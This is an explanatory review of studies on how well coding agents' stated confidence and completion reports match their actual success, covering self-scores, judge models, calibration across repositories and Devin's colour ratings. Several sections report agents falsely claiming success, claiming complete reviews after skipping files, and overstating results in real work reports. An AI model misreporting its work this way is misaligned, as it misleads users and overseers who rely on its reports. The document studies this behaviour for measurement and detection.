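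Each task also has only one outcome per model, and a second run could have gone differently. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested six agent set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. With 100 tasks instead of 500, this variation would be roughly twice as large. If a model failed a task after forecasting a 60% chance of success before the work, repeated runs would show whether the forecast was wrong or the failure was due to chance.

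The paper is also limited in scope. It tested only prompted forecasters, and Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a model trained to recognize failing runs might better distinguish failures from successes. Its results for three models don't make clear whether stronger models judge themselves better.

The bug-finding result depends on success rates that newer agents have exceeded. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks on the repaired benchmark and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. If an agent succeeded on 97% of its tasks while its reviewer still reported 73% on average, as GPT-5.2-Codex's did, the reviewer would be underconfident by 24 points. A prompt that lowered its average estimate by 12 points would increase that error to 36 points.

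## Agents of mid-2026 grading their own finished work

The reviewers in the SWE-bench Pro study were badly overconfident about finished patches, but they ran on models from late 2025. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) reports how four newer models scored their own work. The paper is mainly about whether agents can judge and control how long they work, and the self-scores come from a preliminary study in its appendix.

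### Self-scores on rebuilt programs

The agents worked on ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write a version from scratch without internet access. The official score is the percentage of hidden tests the new program passes.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were asked in their task prompt to print a score from 0 to 100 for their work before stopping, "estimated from your own sense of effort". GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were asked "How well did you do?" in a new message after the run. None of the four could see the hidden tests or the official score.

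| Model | Average official score | Self-score compared with official score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 20 points too high on average |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.1% | 20 points too high on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | consistently too high |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.8% | usually too low, typically by more than 10 points |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 often gave their own work about 80 even when the official score was much lower, and their self-scores correlated little with the results. GPT-5.6 Sol gave scores in the mid-90s to several programs that passed fewer than half their tests. Opus 5 gave 86 to each of two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

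One task was php-src, the source code of the PHP programming language. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both gave themselves about 70, but their official scores were 7% and 14.5%. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko think both models recognized that the work had gone badly but underestimated how badly.

The part of the appendix on self-scores doesn't give the number of runs, so it isn't possible to put an interval around the 20-point average. (A runtime study in the same appendix used 200 runs per harness.)

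Opus 5's tendency to underrate itself may be due more to better programs than to better judgment. A model that always answered 86 would have overrated itself by 21 points at Opus 4.8's average score and underrated itself by 11 points at Opus 5's, which is close to what the two models did. The comparison is rough because the models answered different questions. But an agent that averages 96.8% can't overrate itself by more than 3.2 points on average, while it can underrate itself by much more.

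These results show bias, but they don't give a strict reliability curve, which compares stated probabilities with success rates. Both numbers here are scores for a single run. If an agent gives ten programs 80 each and each one passes 80% of its tests, its self-scores are perfectly accurate, even though no program passed every test.

The paper's plots can mislead for the same reason. Each point is one run, with the official score on the horizontal axis, so overrated runs lie above the diagonal. On a reliability curve, which the plots resemble, overconfidence lies below the diagonal.

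Neither question mentioned the hidden tests, so a model could reasonably have rated its effort or the quality of its code. If it did, a gap between the two scores would partly reflect a misunderstanding about the scale.

### A second model's confidence in the finished run

King and colleagues did ask for a probability of success, but they asked models other than the agents, so this is not strictly self-assessment. Three agent models worked on the harder SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 73.9% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash 74.3% and MiniMax-M3 71.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller open model, Qwen-3.8 27B, then read the records of the runs and estimated the chance that the agent had succeeded in each.

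Confidence reports given in answer to the plain question were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.18 for Qwen. Nearly all of the error was overconfidence, so adding GPT-5.6 Sol's ECE to its success rate gives an estimate of its average reported confidence, about 93%.

The agents did much worse on two other benchmarks in the same study, succeeding on 49% of a set of long tasks and 39% of a set of office workflows. By the same calculation, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was about 95% on the long tasks and 97% on the office workflows. It was also above 90% where the agents usually succeeded.

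In King and colleagues' alternative, the confidence reasoning graph, a model splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims that must all be true. In the paper's example, an agent has to fix a loop that skips the last number when computing an average. The model first splits success into two claims, that the bug is gone and that the agent introduced no new defects. It then restates the first claim in terms of the task, as the claim that the loop must process every intended item exactly once.

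Next, the model attaches evidence from the run to each of the final claims. The agent may have run the repaired function and got the right answer, which supports the claim about the loop. It may have given up on the project's test suite because a dependency would not install, which leaves the claim partly unverified. A model then states the probability that each claim is true, using a separate call for each one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the overall confidence.

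The results on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over the three agents, were as follows. The last row is a calculation from the published success rates.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Plain question, Qwen | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning graph, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Reasoning graph, Qwen | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
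| Always the agent's success rate | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The best-calibrated version has the same Brier score, to two decimals, as a forecaster that ignores the run and always reports the success rate. It is also worse at separating successes from failures than asking the same model the plain question.

Multiplying the claim probabilities probably explains much of the improvement in calibration. Six claims at 95% each give a product of about 74%, close to the agents' actual success rate. King and colleagues tested other ways of combining the same probabilities on 187 runs with synthetic bugs. Averaging them gave an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.57, while multiplying them gave 0.11 and 0.55. Multiplication lowered the confidence estimates, which made them more accurate on average but no better at identifying failures.

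This effect can persist even when the argument is quite flawed. For Qwen's graphs on SWE-bench Verified, three judge models rated only 29% to 54% of the restated claims as keeping the original meaning.

There is some evidence that the graphs add information too. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they raised AUROC on all three benchmarks, most clearly on the office workflows, from 0.50 to 0.67. They also need no record of past outcomes, whereas a forecaster that reports the success rate would need one. A person can also look up which claim lowered a confidence score. One successful office run got only 8% because the graph included the agent's rejected first attempt but left out its correction. Someone reading the run could have found that omission.

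King and colleagues found a similar pattern with harnesses that many developers use. They had Qwen read about 300 runs each from OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. The plain question gave an ECE of 0.19 on both. The graphs reduced ECE to 0.05 for Codex and 0.11 for Claude Code, but AUROC also fell, from 0.63 to 0.61 for Codex and from 0.64 to 0.54 for Claude Code.

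### When the report is just "done"

Most agents give a numerical confidence only when asked, and they finish with a summary saying the work is complete. If these claims of completion are treated as reports of near certainty, they give a single point at the far right of a reliability curve. The point's height is the share of the claims that are true.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured something similar in the other direction, the share of failed runs in which the agent claimed success. The part of the study closest to coding is AppWorld, where agents operate email, payment and shopping apps through code and then record "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents recorded success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record. They ran on old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani left out two agent designs that recorded success every time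 they finished, regardless of the outcome.

The 75.8% is a share of failures, so the share of success claims that were false could be much lower. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and claims success on all 90 and on 8 of its 10 failures. It made a false claim in 80% of its failures, but only 8 of its 98 success claims (about 8%) were false.

Advani's other dataset allows a rough estimate of the second figure, although it covers customer service, not coding. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, succeeded in 8,146 conversations and failed in 1,730, and they falsely claimed success in 616 of the failures. If they claimed success in every conversation that succeeded, about 7% of their success claims were false. The share is higher if they made no claim in some of those conversations.

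The study also suggests why a second model may be too confident when it judges an agent's run. Advani asked five models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Regardless of the outcome, the judges scored completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher when a conversation contained assertive phrases, such as claims that something had "successfully" happened. No judge had an AUROC above 0.65 at separating false claims of success from real successes. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, though it had the advantage of training on past outcomes.

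### Reviews that skipped files

Researchers can also check an agent's claim to have finished against what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench for this in September 2026. It has five review jobs: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, a set of mathematical proofs and a software team's work backlog. All the files for a job fit into each model's context window, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review.

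Smyth and colleagues ran each of 12 models 20 times on each job, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. They counted a file as covered if the agent, or a subagent working for it, had seen a single line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient test, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the runs.

In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the final response was misleading, meaning that the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The type of misleading response also varied a lot by model. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 10% of its incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in 66%. All of Opus 5's misleading responses were false claims of a complete review.

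The explicit claims come closest to confidence reports. Agents claimed a complete review in 409 incomplete runs, and they covered every file in 366 others. Even if they also claimed a complete review in all 366, 53% of these claims would be false, so the rightmost point on the calibration curve for these jobs would be no higher than 47%.

The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each job, and they counted how many the agents failed to report:

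| Coverage and final response | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every file covered | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Incomplete, claimed complete | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 213 | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 | 367 of 478 (77%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file. They missed more because they had left relevant lines unread, not because of the claim itself. Agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and only 2% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap in their review gave their users a warning, but they missed even more defects, partly because admissions were common on the mathematical proofs, where the defects were hard to find.

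OverclaimBench measures whether an agent reports its work truthfully, not whether the result is correct. An agent that covers every file and says so is truthful even if it misses a third of the defects, as these agents did on average. Another agent might find every defect but falsely claim to have covered every file when it skipped ten irrelevant ones. A calibration study measures only the outcome, so it would count the second agent's confidence as justified.

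In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring them raised coverage but didn't make the reports more honest. When a review was still incomplete, the final response was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, because a grader that sees only the final response can't check whether the agent did the work. They note that OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims in an earlier model, o3, by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

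These rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers used large sets of files and spread the evidence for each defect across the files, partly because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

### Reports from everyday work

False claims are less frequent in ordinary use, but still common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and agents against the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37%.

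A report can contain many claims, so the share of bad claims is lower. The accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues publish for their automatic detector imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims they could settle were false or unsupported. A reader who treats every flat statement in these reports as nearly certain would therefore be justified about four times in five. Some of the remaining claims may have been true by luck, since the researchers also counted claims that went beyond the evidence as bad.

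Yang and colleagues separately studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user it should start normally, but it hung on the first try. The tests passed in both cases, so the agents would have had a plausible reason to report high confidence if asked.

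Checking a report against the record works fairly well with a strong model and a good prompt. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. When they also gave it a list of common types of false claim, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. This is much lower than the rate of unfaithful reports that Yang and colleagues found. The two results are compatible, because they count a report as unfaithful even if its only error is a wrong file count.

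### Whether newer models are still overconfident

Agents up to and including GPT-5.6 Sol still usually stated confidence that was too high. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated both its own programs and other agents' patches. Opus 5 was the exception, giving itself low scores on a benchmark where it passed nearly every test. But low self-scores don't guarantee honest reports, since Opus 5 falsely claimed to have done a complete review in 36 of its 100 runs on OverclaimBench.

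The developers' headline results for the models released in September 2026 concern misbehaviour and false claims, which are only indirect evidence about confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it has completed a task. It also describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert something false when the harm seems low.

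OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks. These flags don't measure calibration, because an agent that never invents test results could still report 95% confidence in its patches when only 70% of them work.

The measured rate of false claims depends heavily on the test. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June system card lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Claude Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 left 53 of its 100 reviews incomplete and gave a misleading response in 40 of them.

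## Whether a calibration fitted in one setting holds in another

A team that starts using a coding agent on a new project has no record of outcomes there. It may want to borrow a reliability curve or a correction from a benchmark or from another of its projects. Whether that works depends on what has changed, which could be the repository, the kind of task, the agent or its tools. (Moving between companies adds a further problem, since they may define success differently.)

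### Pooled curves

Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence on 100 tasks in each of two repositories, and succeeds on 95 in the first and 65 in the second. Across both, it succeeds on 160 of 200 tasks, or 80%, so the pooled curve is on the diagonal and the ECE is 0. But the ECE within each repository is 0.15. In the first, the team spends time reviewing patches it could have trusted. In the second, 35% of the patches fail, when 80% confidence implies only 20% should.

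*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a model is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states but looks calibrated on the two together. To fix this, the paper proposes multicalibration, which requires stated confidence to match the success rate within each of many possibly overlapping groups. For a coding agent, the groups could be defined by repository, programming language and size of change.

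Pooling can also make discrimination look better than it is. Suppose an agent reports 90% on every task in an easy repository, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and 50% on every task in a hard one, where it succeeds 50% of the time. With 100 tasks in each, the pooled AUROC is 0.74. Within each repository it is 0.5, so a team that works in just one of them can't use the reports to choose which patches to check.

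### Testing for differences between repositories

The most direct test is to draw a separate calibration curve for each repository, but this takes a lot of data. If an agent reports 80% confidence on 100 tasks in one repository and succeeds on 65% of them, that is clear evidence of overconfidence. With only 20 tasks, a perfectly calibrated agent would succeed on 65% or fewer about 9% of the time, so among a dozen repositories one would probably look overconfident by chance.

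Medical statisticians have the same problem with hospitals. Barreñada, Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling*, studied a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, using 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals. After they merged some small hospitals, the share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72%. One of their methods fits all the hospitals together and treats each hospital's curve as a random departure from an average curve. A simple version for repositories would be:

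log-odds of success = a + b × (log-odds of stated confidence) + u

Here a and b are the same for every repository, as in Platt scaling, and u is a separate shift for each one. The fit also estimates how much these shifts vary. When a repository has few tasks, the method pulls its estimated shift towards zero, so the team is less likely to mistake noise for a real difference.

Such a model gives a confidence interval, which shows how precisely the average curve is estimated, and a prediction interval, which shows where the curve for a new hospital or repository would probably lie. A team with a new repository needs the prediction interval, because the average curve could lie exactly on the diagonal, with a narrow confidence interval, while the curves for individual repositories were 15 points above or below it.

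Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, fitted models of this kind to pull requests (proposed changes that a project can merge or reject) that coding agents opened on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. Differences between repositories accounted for about 39% of the variation in how long pull requests took to be merged or closed, even after adjusting for the change, the agent and the repository's observable features. In 280 repositories with enough pull requests from both agents and people, the variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people. Rejections showed the same pattern.

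Russo's results show that what happens to an agent's work depends heavily on the repository. They can't show that calibration also differs between repositories, because Russo had no confidence reports. But if success rates vary between repositories too, and the agent's confidence doesn't follow them, its calibration will also vary.

Leave-one-repository-out testing checks whether a correction works on a repository that was not used to fit it. Researchers fit the correction on all the repositories but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for each repository.

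A similar name sometimes refers to a weaker check, in which researchers drop one repository at a time from the results and recalculate the scores without refitting anything. *SWE-Time* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents understand changes in a repository over time, includes this check. The four models tested in Claude Code ranked in the same order whichever of 16 repositories was dropped. But weighting repositories equally, instead of tasks, reversed the order of Claude Opus and a Qwen model.

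### Why a constant forecast can look calibrated

SWE-bench Verified particularly needs leave-one-repository-out testing because so many of its tasks come from one project. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) used 499 of the tasks, 230 (46%) of them from Django. With a random split, nearly half of both the fitting tasks and the test tasks would be from Django, and a forecasting method that worked only on Django tasks could still score well. The study therefore left out each of the 12 repositories in turn.

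Their agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, only had to find the files that needed changing. It succeeded if its list included every file in the official fix, which it did on 94% of the tasks. The researchers then tried to forecast success with a simple statistical model that used seven facts available before the run, such as the issue's length, the number of files it named and the repository's size. The same scores apply to these forecasts, although they aren't the agent's own confidence.

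The forecasts had a low ECE (0.015) and a low Brier score (0.058) on the repositories left out of the fitting. But their AUROC was 0.481, about the same as guessing and well below the 0.60 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for a useful forecast.

Always answering the base rate of 94% would do slightly better, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.056. This constant forecast would look good even in separate repositories, because nearly every attempt succeeded, which left little room for success rates to differ. They ranged only from 89% to 100%, and averaged over the tasks, the forecast would differ from the repository's success rate by about 2 points.

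Whether a calibration holds in another setting depends heavily on how success is defined. If success had meant listing exactly the files in the official fix, the agent would have succeeded on only 15% of the tasks, because it often listed test files as well. The constant forecast of 94% would then have been 79 points too high.

Leave-one-repository-out testing can also make a pooled AUROC look too low. Leaving out a repository with a high success rate lowers the average of the others, so a forecast based on that average is lowest where success is most common. Based on the published counts, a forecaster that always reported the success rate of the other 11 repositories would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.39. The score of 0.481 therefore doesn't prove that the seven facts are useless. Calculating AUROC within each repository would avoid the problem, but AUROC is undefined for the six of the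 12 that had no failures.

### Moving to other kinds of task

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, tested whether a correction learned on one benchmark works on others. Their calibrator uses the probabilities that a model assigned to its tokens throughout a run. It reduces them to 48 features of four types:

- how confidence changes from one step to the next
- how much it varies within a step
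- its level and stability in the first and last steps
- the structure of the run, such as the number of steps

A logistic regression then turns the features into a probability of success.

The study used eight benchmarks, none of which tests software engineering. Three test factual or multi-step question answering (SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA), four test difficult reasoning (MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE), and GAIA tests general assistants. The agents wrote Python on all eight to call tools and do calculations, but success meant giving the right final answer, and no agent had to change a repository.

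The researchers fitted the calibrator on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to others. The table compares this with fitting it directly on the target benchmark, using the version that selects the most useful features:

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE | ECE if fitted on target | AUROC | AUROC if fitted on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
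| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The calibrator transferred well between the question-answering benchmarks but not to GPQA, where both ECE and AUROC got much worse. On HLE, the ECE was very poor at 0.50, but the AUROC was as good as after fitting on HLE itself. The calibrator ranked the runs about as well as it could, but its probabilities were at the wrong level. This would be expected if the main change was in the success rate, which is plausible because HLE's questions are extremely hard.

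Zhang and colleagues also fitted a general calibrator on seven of the benchmarks and tested it on GAIA. Its ECE was 0.118, lower than the 0.142 of the best calibrator fitted on GAIA. But the one fitted on GAIA had a better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245) and AUROC (0.69 against 0.65), even though it was fitted on at most 165 tasks. The general calibrator's Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 from always reporting 50% confidence.

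A general calibrator might give a team a reasonable starting level of confidence before it has outcomes of its own. The study gives little reason to expect it to pick out the bad patches. It also didn't test whether the calibrator carries over to repository work, where Siddiq and colleagues found higher calibration error than on isolated functions.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

If only the success rate has changed, there is a simple correction. Suppose a team has forecasts that are calibrated where 35% of tasks succeed, and wants to use them where 22% succeed. (These were the success rates of GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro in the February 2026 study on SWE-bench Pro.) The correction adds the difference between the two base-rate logits (logarithms of the odds) to the logit of the forecast. For a forecast of 70%:

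logit(0.70) + logit(0.22) − logit(0.35) = 0.847 − 1.266 + 0.619 = 0.20

A logit of 0.20 converts back to a probability of about 55%.

Bayes' rule explains why this works. In the first setting, the odds of success before seeing a forecast are 0.35 to 0.65, or 0.54. A forecast of 70% means odds of 2.33, so seeing it multiplies the odds by 4.33. In the second setting, the starting odds are 0.28. Multiplying them by 4.33 gives odds of 1.22, which is again a probability of 55%.

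The calculation assumes that a 70% forecast is equally strong evidence of success in both settings. More exactly, it assumes that the share of successful tasks that get each forecast is the same in both settings, that the same is true of failed tasks, and that only the success rate has changed. Statisticians call this label shift.

In a new repository, the corrected forecast can be too high or too low. If the tests are weak, the agent may be just as confident in its bad patches as in its good ones. A 70% forecast is then no evidence that a patch is good, and the right estimate is the repository's overall success rate of 22%, but the correction still gives 55%. Alternatively, the new repository may just have more hard tasks, and the agent may give those tasks lower forecasts. The few tasks that still get a 70% forecast may then succeed 70% of the time, and the correction would make an accurate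 forecast 15 points too low.

The team also needs to know the new base rate. If it has seen 22 successes in 100 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate runs from 15% to 31%, and the corrected forecast could be from 43% to 66%. The correction also works only if the original forecasts are calibrated, so an agent's raw confidence reports would usually need recalibration first.

### Moving to a new agent

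Cao (September 2026) tried this correction in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, an audit of a statistical model that uses an agent's first steps to predict how its run will end. The predictor gives one probability that the run will succeed and another that it will fail, and it stops the run when either reaches 95%, to save the cost of finishing it. These probabilities, like the forecasts of file-finding, aren't the agent's own confidence reports.

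The data were 4,989 runs by ten agents on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Cao fitted the predictor on nine agents, applied it to the tenth, and repeated this for each agent. It stopped 2,822 runs early:

| Prediction | Runs stopped | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2,465 | 96.6% | 94.6% |
| Failure | 357 | 96.1% | 85.4% |

The predicted successes look well calibrated overall, but predicted successes for GPT-5 mini were correct only 78% of the time, so the predictor was 19 points overconfident for that agent. Correcting for GPT-5 mini's base rate only reduced the gap to 14 points, even though Cao calculated that rate from the outcomes, which a team with a new agent wouldn't have.

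For predicted failures, the correction cut the overall gap from 10.6 points to 4.2, but nearly all of this improvement came from one agent, Gemini 3 Pro. The data record all of its runs as successes, so all 25 of its predicted failures were wrong, and a correction that uses a success rate of 100% fixes them automatically. Without those 25 runs, the gap was already about 4.2 points before any correction.

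Cao then tested whether calibration varies widely between agents. Because agents are easier to compare when they share a predictor, Cao left out two at a time, fitted one predictor on the other eight and applied it to both. Across all 45 pairs, the median difference between the two agents' corrected gaps was 1.8 points for predicted successes. For predicted failures, it was 3.9 points across the 35 pairs with enough data. Both medians are below the 5-point threshold Cao had set in advance for broad variation. However, a median could easily miss one badly calibrated agent, because each agent is in only 9 of the 45 pairs.

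Cao therefore also looked for "target-specific" errors, meaning errors confined to a particular agent and a particular kind of prediction. Two combinations met the criteria. Predicted successes for GPT-5 mini were typically 13.8 points too confident after the correction, and predicted failures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 11.1 points too confident. Both errors persisted whichever other agent was left out, in both halves of the tasks, and at every stopping threshold with enough data.

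The term describes where the errors appear, not what causes them or whether the same agents would make them on another benchmark. When Cao repeated the analysis on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, no run by GPT-5 mini reached the threshold for a predicted success. Claude Opus 4.6 had 45 predicted failures with a gap of 6 points, but the 95% interval ran from −11 to 26 points. These data are too limited to confirm or rule out either error.

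The audit is also an easier test than most teams would face. All ten agents attempted the same 500 tasks, so the predictor could learn from nine agents' runs on the same tasks where it judged the tenth. A team that adopts a new agent for its own code changes both the agent and the tasks.

A team can still catch an error as large as GPT-5 mini's fairly quickly if it lets some runs finish after the predictor would have stopped them. If 97% confidence were accurate, about one of the first 30 predicted successes would fail, but at GPT-5 mini's actual success rate, six or seven would.

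### Search, running code and training for calibration

An agent's tools can also affect its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, compared web search with a tool for running Python. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, without tools, with a tool and instructions for using it, and after reinforcement learning (training by reward) to use the tool. For each benchmark, they measured average confidence on the questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups:

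| Benchmark | Tool | No tool | With tool | After training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Python | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with Python. The researchers' explanation is that a search nearly always returns something, which the model treats as support for its answer, while faulty code often produces an error message. This is plausible, but the search questions were factual and the Python questions were mathematical, so the kind of question could also matter. Simply giving the model Python also lowered its accuracy on all three mathematics benchmarks (from 63% to 49% on MATH-500), and its confidence may have fallen partly because it used the tool poorly.

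Coding agents both search and read files in a repository and run code and tests. If the pattern holds for them, an agent that has only read the code should be more overconfident than one that has run it. But the small model was still 87% to 89% confident in its wrong answers after running Python.

Xuan and colleagues then trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters to give calibrated confidence when they used search. An obvious reward is one point for a correct answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence. But under this reward, correct and wrong answers both score zero when the stated confidence is 0%, so a model can do tolerably well by giving wrong answers with low confidence. The 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE of 0.09 on NQ, but its accuracy was only 22%, compared with 43% after ordinary search training. The researchers' preferred reward gives every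 correct answer at least one point and every wrong answer at most zero. It kept accuracy at 46% and reduced ECE from 0.53 to 0.30.

The improvement carried over to SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions that the models hadn't trained on:

| Model | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, calibration training | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
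| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

AUROC rose for all three models, so the training did more than lower their confidence.

Xuan and colleagues also replaced the local copy of Wikipedia used in training with a commercial web search service, and report that the trained models were still better calibrated. But the better search service also improved calibration substantially by itself. Without calibration training, the smallest model's ECE on the same questions fell from 0.61 to about 0.2, because its accuracy rose from 35% to 76% while its average confidence stayed above 95%.

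For mathematics with Python, the researchers ran a new round of training with the same reward, so the results show how well the method works in another setting, not whether a trained model stays calibrated when its tools change. ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on the harder AIME 2024 problems.

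## Confidence ratings in companies, where success means a merged change

A company that uses a coding agent rarely has hidden tests for its own issues, but it can easily record whether someone merged the agent's pull request. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, cites this outcome as evidence for the confidence ratings it shows its customers.

### Devin's colours

Devin rates its confidence green, yellow or red. Cognition (2025) introduced the ratings in April for tickets in the issue trackers Linear and Jira. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) extended them in May to Devin's working sessions, where they appear at the start, after Devin makes a plan, and whenever it answers a question about the code. If the rating is green, Devin goes ahead with its plan. Otherwise it asks clarifying questions and waits for the user's approval, and good answers can raise the rating.

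The announcement gives one figure, that green sessions are twice as likely as red ones to produce a merged pull request. Very different merge rates fit this ratio:

| Green sessions merged | Red sessions merged | AUROC, with equal numbers of each and no yellow |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 0.71 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.60 |

If a bad change hurts a team as much as a good one helps it, the team should let Devin start green tasks in the first case and no tasks in the second. The ratio alone shows only that the merge rate for red tasks is at most 50%.

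Cognition also doesn't give the number of sessions. If 8 of 10 green sessions and 4 of 10 red ones ended in a merge, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.9 to 4.5. With 1,000 sessions of each colour and the same rates, it would run from 1.8 to 2.2.

Differences between customers could produce the ratio even if the colours didn't help predict merges for any single customer. Suppose one customer merges 80% of Devin's work and another merges 20%, whatever the colour. If the first customer has 200 of the 300 green sessions but only 50 of the 300 red ones, 60% of all green sessions and 30% of all red ones end in a merge.

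The way the product works could have a similar effect. Suppose Devin's work is good enough to merge 60% of the time for both colours, but users approve only half of the red plans. Green sessions would then end in a merge 60% of the time and red ones 30%, because users reacted to the colour. It's also unclear which rating Cognition counted when a session began red and turned green after the user answered a question.

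### When users start only the green tasks

Cognition encourages customers to score many issues at once and give Devin only those with the highest confidence. In its current guide, Cognition recommends assigning red tickets to a human engineer and explains how a green label could start a session automatically.

This is a sensible way to use the ratings, but it makes them harder to check. A customer who doesn't start a red task never learns how Devin would have done on it. The red tasks that customers do start are probably unusual. A developer may start one because it is easier than it looks, which would raise the merge rate for red, or because nobody else wants it, which might lower the rate.

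Choosing which issues to start also changes the overall merge rate. Suppose a company has 40 green issues, of which Devin would solve 80%, and 60 red ones, of which it would solve 40%. If the company starts them all, 56% succeed. If it starts only the green ones, 80% succeed, although the agent and its calibration are the same. The company could keep checking the red ratings by also starting a small random share of the red issues.

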